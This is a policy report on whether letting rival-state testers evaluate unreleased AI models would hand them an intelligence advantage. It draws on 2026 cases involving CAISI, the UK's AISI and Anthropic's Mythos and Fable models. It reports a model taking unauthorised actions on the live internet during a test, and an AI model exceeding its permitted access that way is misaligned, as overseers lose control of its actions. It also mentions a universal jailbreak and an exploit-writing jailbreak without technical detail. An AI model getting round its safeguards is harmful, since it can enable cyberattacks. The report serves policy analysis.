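# Whether testing AI models before release gives a rival state an intelligence advantage

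## What pre-release evaluation is and who has been given access

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people outside the company that built it, before its public release. Companies arrange it mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The testers examine what a new model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon, and how it behaves, such as whether it keeps to the limits its users set. Some testers are private firms, and others work for governments.

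A government that tests a model before release learns about it before the public does. This causes little worry when the tester and the developer live under the same government, but more when the tester is foreign. The hard case is a tester who works for a rival state, which in current debates usually means Chinese experts examining American models. People disagree about whether such testers would give their state an intelligence advantage, in the espionage sense of information that it can use to its benefit and would not otherwise have had by then. Those who expect a large advantage point to lead time and secrets, while those who expect a small one answer that new capabilities soon become public anyway and that AI researchers publish most of their methods.

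In this report, "host" means the developer that opens a model to testing, or the state that the developer belongs to. "Tester" means the outside body that examines the model.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins with an agreement, which developers in the United States and Britain enter voluntarily. The American agreements are memoranda of understanding between individual companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cover testing before and after release, and joint research.

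The developer then supplies a version of the model, often different from the one customers will get. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model is capable of helping. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the 5 May 2026 announcement that contains most of the public information about the American arrangements.

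In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity and biology, on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed all the steps in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed them all, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Such scores are only part of what testers collect. Many models now work as agents, which take long chains of actions without a person prompting each one, and the end result may not show what happened along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake in the process, which only someone who reads every step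 will notice. A careful tester therefore ends up with long records of how an unreleased model works, as well as its scores.

The findings then go to the developer, which decides what to change. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. The findings also reach the American government. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies. One purpose of the agreements, according to NIST, is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The American government therefore treats pre-release evaluation partly as a source of intelligence about the race, and a rival's institute would probably do the same.

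How much the public sees varies. AISI published its April results on Mythos. CAISI also used to publish results but stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, the Associated Press reported. The same month, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The review covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep tight control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

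### What the tester can see

Agreements differ in how far they let the tester into the model, and the usual vocabulary has three grades.

With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees only the model's outputs, roughly as a paying customer does. This is enough to test a model on the 32-step network attack, because the tester only has to set the task, give the model tools and watch how it uses them.

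Grey-box access adds some internal information, most commonly the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model refuses to give a hazardous step in a chemical procedure. A black-box tester sees only the refusal, but a grey-box tester can also check how probable the correct answer was at that point, and may find that it was nearly as probable as the refusal.

White-box access lets the tester examine the model's weights and internal computations. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A white-box tester could, for example, record the internal computations while the model answers and look for a pattern that appears when it detects that it is being tested. The tester doesn't have to take a copy of the weights, since the developer can supervise the work on its own machines. Everyone already has white-box access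 to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Testers with any of these grades of access, even black-box access, may be given a reduced-safeguard version, which is a copy of the model that refuses fewer requests. In August 2026, for example, AISI's testers caught Mythos 5, the successor to the April version, taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later explained that the model had been running without its safeguards and with deliberate internet access, according to the Turkish business daily Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*.

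Anthropic's products show why the difference matters. The company sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.1, which is available to the general public, has strict protections in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is available only to approved organisations. A foreign institute can buy access to Fable 5.1 like any other customer and study it for months without learning what the underlying model can do in the two fields that matter most to a security service.

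### Who has access now

CAISI has the broadest publicly known arrangements, with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and the May announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, so part of this work may never become public.

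CAISI is nonetheless a small office, with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. It recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. If the officials are right, American test results now reach the president's advisers almost directly.

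The leading foreign tester is AISI, which the British government, an American ally, set up in 2023. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's. Besides Mythos, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September 2026. AISI has no power to demand a model, so it depends on the goodwill of American companies for access.

The European Union got access later, and its access was more limited. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. This was not pre-release evaluation in the strict sense, because foreign customers had already used the model before losing access in June, when the US government imposed temporary export restrictions. By September Anthropic had also announced the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

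### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let Britain's AISI test the model before release, while giving comparable American organisations access. The newspaper described this as the first time a major model had been released without AISI seeing it. TNW, which summarised the story, had not verified it independently, but the British government did not dispute it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

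Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, and Bloomberg later reported that AISI had received no explanation. Some British officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked the company to hold the model back. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, describes that suspicion as unconfirmed. According to the same account, Anthropic came closest to an official position in the week of the launch, when it said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. This at least implies that Washington had some say in who got the model and when.

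Later events made the suspicion more plausible but did not prove it. Bloomberg reported in September that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. The policy changed again on 12 October, when Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced in a speech that AISI would be able to test the leading models before release after all. Bloomberg covered the speech, and NDTV Profit carried it as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is.

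Nobody in this episode accused Britain of spying. Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, explained it by saying that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If Washington sees a close ally this way, it is unlikely to invite a rival to test its models.

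### Rival states

No rival state is publicly known to have tested an American frontier model before its release. A secret arrangement is possible, but there is no public evidence of one, and the American government has just spent a month hesitating over access even for Britain, an ally.

The US government's CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI did not need the company to grant it access, and anyone with enough computing power could have learned the same things at the same time.

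All the evidence on what a rival's testers would gain is therefore indirect, and none of it settles the question as one documented case would. This evidence comes from the experience of allied testers, from what researchers have extracted from models they could only query, from how quickly one country's models have followed another's, and from inspections between rivals in other fields, such as arms control.

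The US and Chinese governments talk about testing. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News). They also agreed to what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

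The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as telling an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the US and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He was describing an exchange of methods, not an offer of access to models. Testing practices include which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how to read the logs afterwards. An American official could explain how to build a simulated network attack without revealing how any unreleased model had performed in it. Sharing practices does give away some information, because a list of tests shows which risks the testers worry about, but far less than a tester gets from the model itself.

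Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards stressed their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains nothing about access to models. He said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. In the same week the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. An administration with these priorities may well exchange testing methods with Beijing. Giving Chinese testers access to an unreleased model would be a much bigger step, and neither government has announced such access.

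### What would count as an advantage

Information gives a rival state an intelligence advantage only if it is new to the rival, arrives earlier than it otherwise would have, and is something the rival can use.

Each condition can fail on its own. A training method is not new to a state whose own laboratories have already worked it out. A benchmark score obtained two days before the developer publishes it is new, but it gives the state only a two-day lead. A detailed account of how to train a model on several hundred thousand advanced chips may be new and early, but it is of little use to a country that cannot get the chips.

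The second condition involves the head start, which is the time between the tester learning a fact and the rival state being able to learn it anyway. For an ordinary public release, the head start often runs roughly from the test to the release date, since the rival can then open an account and run its own tests. It can last longer when the release is restricted. Everyone could read about Mythos 5.1 from 1 September, but only approved organisations could use it, so whatever a tester learned by using it would have stayed exclusive well past the launch.

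AISI's April test shows how the conditions work together. If a rival's institute had run the same simulated attack some weeks before the British results came out, the finding that a model could complete all 32 steps would have been new to the rival, unless it had a comparable model of its own. The rival's lead on that finding would have lasted only those weeks, because publication gave the headline figure to everybody. The rival could have used the finding by hurrying to repair its own networks or telling its own developers that the goal was within reach. But if AISI did not release the records of how the model found its way through the network, the rival would have kept its head start on those details even after the score was published.

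The definition covers the rival's gains, whether or not the host loses anything. For example, a rival that fixes security flaws in its hospitals' computers a month sooner has gained an intelligence advantage, though the host may be no worse off unless its own spies were relying on those flaws.

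## The case that early access gives a rival lead time and secrets

The American government wants early access to new models. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to voluntarily let the government test powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Several agencies develop the classified tests used to decide which models qualify, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks. According to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the early access is meant to give agencies time to strengthen American networks against what a model can do. The order reportedly started with a 90-day period, which was shortened after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*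 (2026).

People who fear a rival's testers can argue that if a month's notice is useful to Washington, it would be useful to Beijing too, and a Chinese tester would get that notice.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July 2026 that his department had restricted two Anthropic models because of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues that the United States cannot give its adversaries "cyber capabilities that may soon be the world's best". Kessler was defending a rule about foreign users in general, and the institute was worried about company staff and thieves, so neither was talking about foreign testers. But much of their reasoning also applies to testers, who work with the same model that a customer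 or a thief would, usually sooner and often with fewer safeguards. That reasoning suggests five things that a rival could gain.

### What a rival's testers could gain

A state that learns early what a model can break into can repair its own networks before anyone uses the model against them. This could undermine the host state's own cyber operations. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If Chinese testers had run Mythos on copies of Chinese government systems, Beijing could have fixed some of the vulnerabilities the NSA hoped to exploit.

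Testers can keep whatever the model produces. An American official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems within hours, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Suppose a rival's testers ask the model to find flaws in the code of a widely used email server. The testers record a score, and their intelligence service gets the list of flaws. The developer can end the testers' access the next day, but the list stays useful until someone repairs the flaws. A developer that supervises the test would notice an attack on a real hospital. It would have more trouble recognizing a request to find bugs in public code as suspicious, because such requests are an ordinary part of cybersecurity evaluations.

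Early access could help a rival copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it imitates the other's abilities. American officials already suspect Chinese companies of doing this with American models. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that in July 2026 Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for stolen intellectual property after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a system said to rival some of the best American models. A pre-release tester could start collecting outputs before any customer. A tester given a version with reduced safeguards could also collect answers that the public version refuses to give. How much this would help depends on how many outputs the developer lets the tester take away.

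Early access could let a rival learn a model's weaknesses. The most useful might be a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In June 2026 the head of AISI's red team, the group that attacks models to find their flaws, said that the institute's cybersecurity testers had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Stack. AISI works for an ally and was open about its progress, but a rival's testers could report minor flaws and keep a universal jailbreak secret. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, that jailbreak might give the rival much of Mythos's capability for the price of a Fable subscription. It would become more useful on release day, when anyone can buy the model, and would stay useful until somebody else found the flaw and the developer fixed it.

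A tester who examines several models in a row can see how fast a developer is improving and in which fields. The America First Policy Institute suggests that developers could report regularly to the American government on their unannounced models, including benchmark scores, the computing power used to run them, and known vulnerabilities. A rival government would want the same information. Its testers could measure the scores directly, though they would probably have to guess at the computing power. They might also find out how well a new model does AI research, which would help their state judge how soon the next one will arrive.

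These gains differ in how much they harm the host. A rival that only gets a warning may just use it to protect itself, but one that keeps a list of flaws in American software, or a way around an American model's safeguards, can use it to attack.

### The request in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, organised a meeting in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese research institute asked Anthropic executives there to give the Chinese government access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the exchange, and Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Times story in Portuguese.

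Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding flaws in software for a general release and had given it only to the federal government and about 40 organisations. The request alarmed the National Security Council, which advises the president. Some of Trump's staff became more convinced that Beijing would go to any lengths to close the gap with American AI.

The officials may have been right about Beijing's intentions, but the request is weak evidence of what Beijing intended. According to Exame, the request did not come from the Chinese government, although the government would have received the access. It shows that someone at a Chinese institute thought the model was worth asking for, but not what Beijing would have done with it. A state that wanted to copy Mythos or attack with it would have asked for access, but so would a state that feared it, as Chinese officials reportedly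 do.

The request also wasn't for pre-release evaluation in the usual sense. Mythos Preview was already in use at those 40 organisations, and Exame's account mentions no plan to test it and share the findings with Anthropic. A proposal for supervised access with an agreed list of tests would have been easier to defend, though it might have got the same answer.

### The export controls of June 2026

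Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

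The government never published a full explanation, and the partial ones differ. The official reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick gave this reason in a letter seen by Reuters, whose story Dawn ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5.

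The jailbreak was real but apparently small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, including Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, China already had a domestic model with the particular ability that prompted the order.

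David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed the company. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been told about the jailbreak, had said it posed no serious risk and refused to fix it.

The direct link to China comes from one unnamed source "familiar with the matter", who told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. The suspicion may be well founded, and the government would have good reasons to keep the details secret, but no other evidence for it is public.

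On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what facts supported his finding about military intelligence and whether other publicly available models had the same capability (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At his hearing in July, Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to CAISI's work. He gave no findings and acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter.

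Lutnick had lifted the controls by then. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, after his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. On 30 June, after another review of diversion risks, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

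### Whether the controls were about testers

The wording of Lutnick's letter was broad enough to cover a foreign institute's testers, because they are foreign persons. Chatham House counts safety institutes outside the United States among those that lost access, but the published parts of the letter don't mention them specifically.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between kinds of access. Governments want to see what a model can do, independent evaluators check whether it is safe, and companies' security teams use it to find security flaws in their own systems. The June controls applied to foreigners in all three groups, so they are poor evidence of what Washington thinks about evaluators in particular.

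AISI's position in June is another reason to doubt that the controls were a judgment on foreign testing. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had let AISI and the American government attack Fable 5's safeguards. AISI's testers said they were well on the way to a universal jailbreak, which would have been far more serious than anything in the Amazon report. If American officials had been worried about foreign testers learning a model's weaknesses, they would have had good reason to object to this testing, but the published accounts of the order mention no such objection.

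The September dispute over Mythos 5.1 is more relevant because a foreign tester lost pre-release access while similar American organisations kept it. But ITPro described the resulting fear as being about growing "protectionism" among American developers, which is a different concern from espionage.

The legal theory behind the June letter may matter more for testers than the letter did. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, since the user never receives the software. The June letter treated remote access to a model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this novel, and one of Anthropic's customers went to court to have the order set aside. If the theory stands, the government could require foreign testers to get a licence before they query a model at all, even with only black-box access.

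The episode gives some support to one of the five gains, since American officials evidently thought that a foreign intelligence service could do harm by using Mythos and were willing to shut down a major commercial product over it. They said little about advance warning or a developer's plans. Semafor raised distillation as a possible danger, but in its own explanation, without attributing the point to its source.

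### Models that only the staff have seen

The America First Policy Institute thinks the June controls missed the most important models, which are the ones AI companies haven't yet disclosed. Companies train new models all the time, and their staff use them for weeks or months while engineers prepare them for sale. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. The institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

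Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not any successors. Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore have been barred from Mythos 5 but still free to use a better model. Some reports suggest that a successor finished training in late June. Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap, because its provisions on access and testing cover only models that a company plans to release.

According to the institute, this creates two dangers. A foreign state might steal an undisclosed model and so get better hacking tools than the American agencies that defend against it. Or an employee might misuse one on a foreign state's behalf. The institute says that more than half of the researchers at the top companies are foreign nationals, and that perhaps as many as half are unvetted Chinese nationals. It names no case of an employee handing over an undisclosed model.

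All of this concerns thieves and staff, but it is also useful for thinking about testers, because pre-release evaluation happens in the same period. A tester joins the small group of people who know what an undisclosed model can do. If the model is about two months ahead of the public ones, a Chinese tester would see its capabilities roughly two months before Chinese customers or researchers could, or somewhat less if the developer brings testers in late.

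The institute's remedy, however, is more testing. It wants American agencies to learn about a new model as soon as the model matches its developer's best, whatever its stage of development. The institute objects to companies keeping secrets from Washington. It would presumably object even more strongly to Chinese testers, but that would require a separate argument.

### What has to be true for the case to work

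A head start helps a rival only if it is long enough to use. American officials seem to consider a month useful for strengthening networks, given the 30 days in the executive order. A month is also plenty of time to collect a list of software flaws. It would be less useful to a laboratory that has to plan and train a new model in response, so a short head start helps with some of the five gains more than others.

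Testers also have to be able to learn something useful from the tests. RUSI points out that developers admit the limits of pre-release tests. Many of the tasks are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the results vary with the tools that testers build around the model. A good score doesn't establish that the model would be useful in a real operation, so a rival that got only the scores might overrate or underrate the model. This objection is weaker when testers run the model on real code and keep the flaws it finds.

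Finally, the rival must have no equally good source, but for released models it often has one. According to Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Chinese businesses, including large technology companies, have been getting round Anthropic's restrictions and using its models, although the company has started to ask some customers for a photograph and a government identity document. RUSI relays Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The case for an advantage is therefore much stronger for unreleased and restricted models, which a rival can't get by opening an account under a false name.

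Even for those models, some of the evidence for the danger also weakens the case against testers. If a China-linked group did get into Mythos, as Semafor's source claimed, Beijing may have been able to use the model without any testers. If unvetted employees could pass on undisclosed models, as the America First Policy Institute fears, Beijing has a possible source better than any supervised test. Testers would add the most to a rival's knowledge where the developer has already shut out thieves and fake accounts, and it is unclear whether any developer has.

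## The case that early access gives a rival little it would not soon have

People who expect a rival to gain little can accept that its testers would learn things early, because they think almost everything the testers learned would soon reach the rival by other routes. Developers make money by releasing models, so a capability that testers see in private is usually on sale within months. AI researchers publish their methods, so a rival's engineers can read how the work is done. And an evaluation measures a model without improving it. A Chinese tester who watched an unreleased American model solve a hard problem would learn that a model could do it, but would have no better idea of how to build one.

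The claim about release holds for most models, though the interval varies. Chinese researchers use released American models through proxies abroad, as do the businesses that get round Anthropic's restrictions, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). Chinese developers also catch up. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that visitors see), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Fable 5 was then five weeks old and had been switched off for about half of that time because of the export controls. A Chinese tester who studied its front-end coding in May would have reported on an ability that a Beijing company would match by mid-July. This is only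 one leaderboard for one skill, but supporters of this position have such cases in mind.

Restricted releases are the exception. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic was still keeping it out of general release. OpenAI limited its own cybersecurity model to vetted users the same month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). For such models, the case depends on what researchers publish and what a rival can learn from an evaluation.

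### Four risks of working with a rival

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identified four risks a state takes when its researchers work on AI safety with those of a rival. The joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It might help the rival more than it helps the state that is ahead. It might expose secrets about things other than AI, since two countries studying how an AI could attack their power grids have to discuss how those grids work. And it might give the rival's people a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

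They then assessed these risks in four kinds of work: ways of verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise against trying the latter two.

Bucknall and colleagues agree with the optimists, though with several exceptions, that evaluations are unlikely to advance the frontier directly, because they assess a system rather than improve it.

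Testers use elicitation techniques to get the best possible performance out of a model. A simple example is telling the model to "think step by step." This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A rival that learned a better elicitation technique could apply it to its own models at once, with no new training.

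Tests can also guide a developer. A laboratory that wants a model to be good at writing malware can run each new version through a reliable test of this ability and keep the changes that raise the score. Without the test, it would have to guess which changes had helped.

In some fields, the test itself contains secrets. To write a good test of whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon, an expert has to write down which steps are difficult. Bucknall and colleagues also put biological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks in this group. They see much less danger in tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, and suggest that rivals start with those. They also mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private, which might eventually make tests in the sensitive fields easier to share.

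These exceptions all concern test methods because those are the paper's main subject. It includes little about letting a rival's testers use an unreleased model. The closest it comes is a warning that joint testing may require giving partners privileged access to models, which the partners could compromise. So the paper supports the view that much evaluation research is safe to share, but it doesn't show that giving a rival access to a model is safe.

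If Chinese testers brought their own tests to an American model, the American tests would stay secret, and the Americans might learn something from what the Chinese chose to measure. But the exchange of methods that Scott Bessent proposed in November could pass on elicitation techniques and scoring methods. That risk is greatest in cybersecurity and weapons, where both governments most want good tests.

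MacCarthy proposes a system that would not need testers from a rival state. A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model, including Chinese open-weight models, against them. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one. This system resembles the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe, because these mostly record what everyone involved already knows.

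### What the field publishes

AI research has long been open, and that openness has extended to China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Chinese laboratory, published deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the whole field. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers still collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries.

Much of the work on evaluation is still public. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has a similar tool called Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Beijing company Moonshot AI. An international network of safety institutes used both tools in a trial of joint testing. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published a report on their joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1. A Chinese institute can download the software and read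 the report without asking anybody, although it won't get the test questions that institutes keep private.

Companies disclose less about their own tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 questions such as whether a company reveals the computing power used in its final training run. Most companies published their evaluation results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

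The claim that the field publishes its methods is no longer true of how the leading companies train their models. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, averaged 36.

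The actual change is somewhat smaller than the fall suggests. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025, and six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, did not submit reports, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. But some companies did stop disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs, which scored well overall, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

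Open-weight models provide less information than their name suggests. Anyone who downloads one can see its architecture, but not the data or the code that produced it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with its full data recipe.

A rival can't simply read how the best American models are made. That secrecy weakens the case only if testing would reveal what companies keep secret, and a black-box tester never sees the training data. Companies also can't keep everything from competitors by withholding it from the public, because researchers change jobs. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, used to work for OpenAI. Researchers can keep every promise of confidentiality and still remember which approaches were worth the effort.

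### From o1 to R1

The best-known test of whether secrecy about methods protects a lead began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of this reasoning. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens what works. It also said that o1 did better when it had longer to think, but it did not publish the training method in detail.

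In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1 came out, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Yoon, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, calls R1 "China's answer to OpenAI's o1 series". Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, write that it placed Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier".

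Other laboratories learned from o1 that such a model could be built, but not how to build it. That knowledge is valuable because many research approaches fail. A laboratory that knows an approach has worked elsewhere can spend more on it and persist through early failures. DeepSeek worked out the rest without seeing o1's reasoning, so hiding it evidently did not protect OpenAI's lead for long.

OpenAI's public release showed everyone that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek did not need a Chinese tester inside the company to find out. Singer and Sheehan add that China's leaders seem to have been surprised by their developers' success, which makes it less likely that R1 came from a state effort to collect American secrets.

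But it's unclear how much DeepSeek relied on o1. Four months is a short time to start and finish such a project, so DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning models. If it was, knowing that o1 worked made little difference, and knowing sooner would have made little difference too.

If DeepSeek did rely on o1, a Chinese tester who saw o1 in July 2024 could have told DeepSeek about it two months before the launch, and R1 might have arrived up to two months sooner. Even black-box testing can show that such a model is possible, because the tester only has to see it succeed. A rival that replicates quickly will soon catch up after a public release, but it can also make good use of an early hint.

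R1 is also only one case, and other capabilities may be harder to copy, especially if they require more computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released as of 20 October 2026 was estimated to have used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. If an American model's abilities depend on a much larger training run, a Chinese laboratory could know what the model can do and still be unable to reproduce it. Early access would then be worth little because the rival would lack the chips, regardless of how fast news of the capability spread.

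Mythos may be an example of slower replication. In November 2026 Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity firm TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Chinese models were reportedly narrowing the gap with American ones in cybersecurity. If that is right, some gap remained seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, whereas DeepSeek released a competitor to o1 within four months. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows what their unreleased models can do.

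### What the host would get in return

Supporters of contact with China also argue that information would flow both ways. In July 2026, after Washington and Beijing had agreed to new talks on AI safety, former American officials said that such talks would serve US security (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). One of them, Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and what has succeeded or failed. She warned that without this contact, Americans would be shut out of what China is doing and lose the ability to understand its vulnerabilities or exploit them.

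Chu was talking about dialogue, but the same argument could apply to mutual testing. If American experts could examine unreleased Chinese models, the United States would get some early warning in return for what it gave away.

This argument fits poorly with the claim that a rival would gain little. If Americans would learn useful things from such contact, the Chinese presumably would too. Reciprocity might still make the exchange worthwhile, despite what the Chinese would gain.

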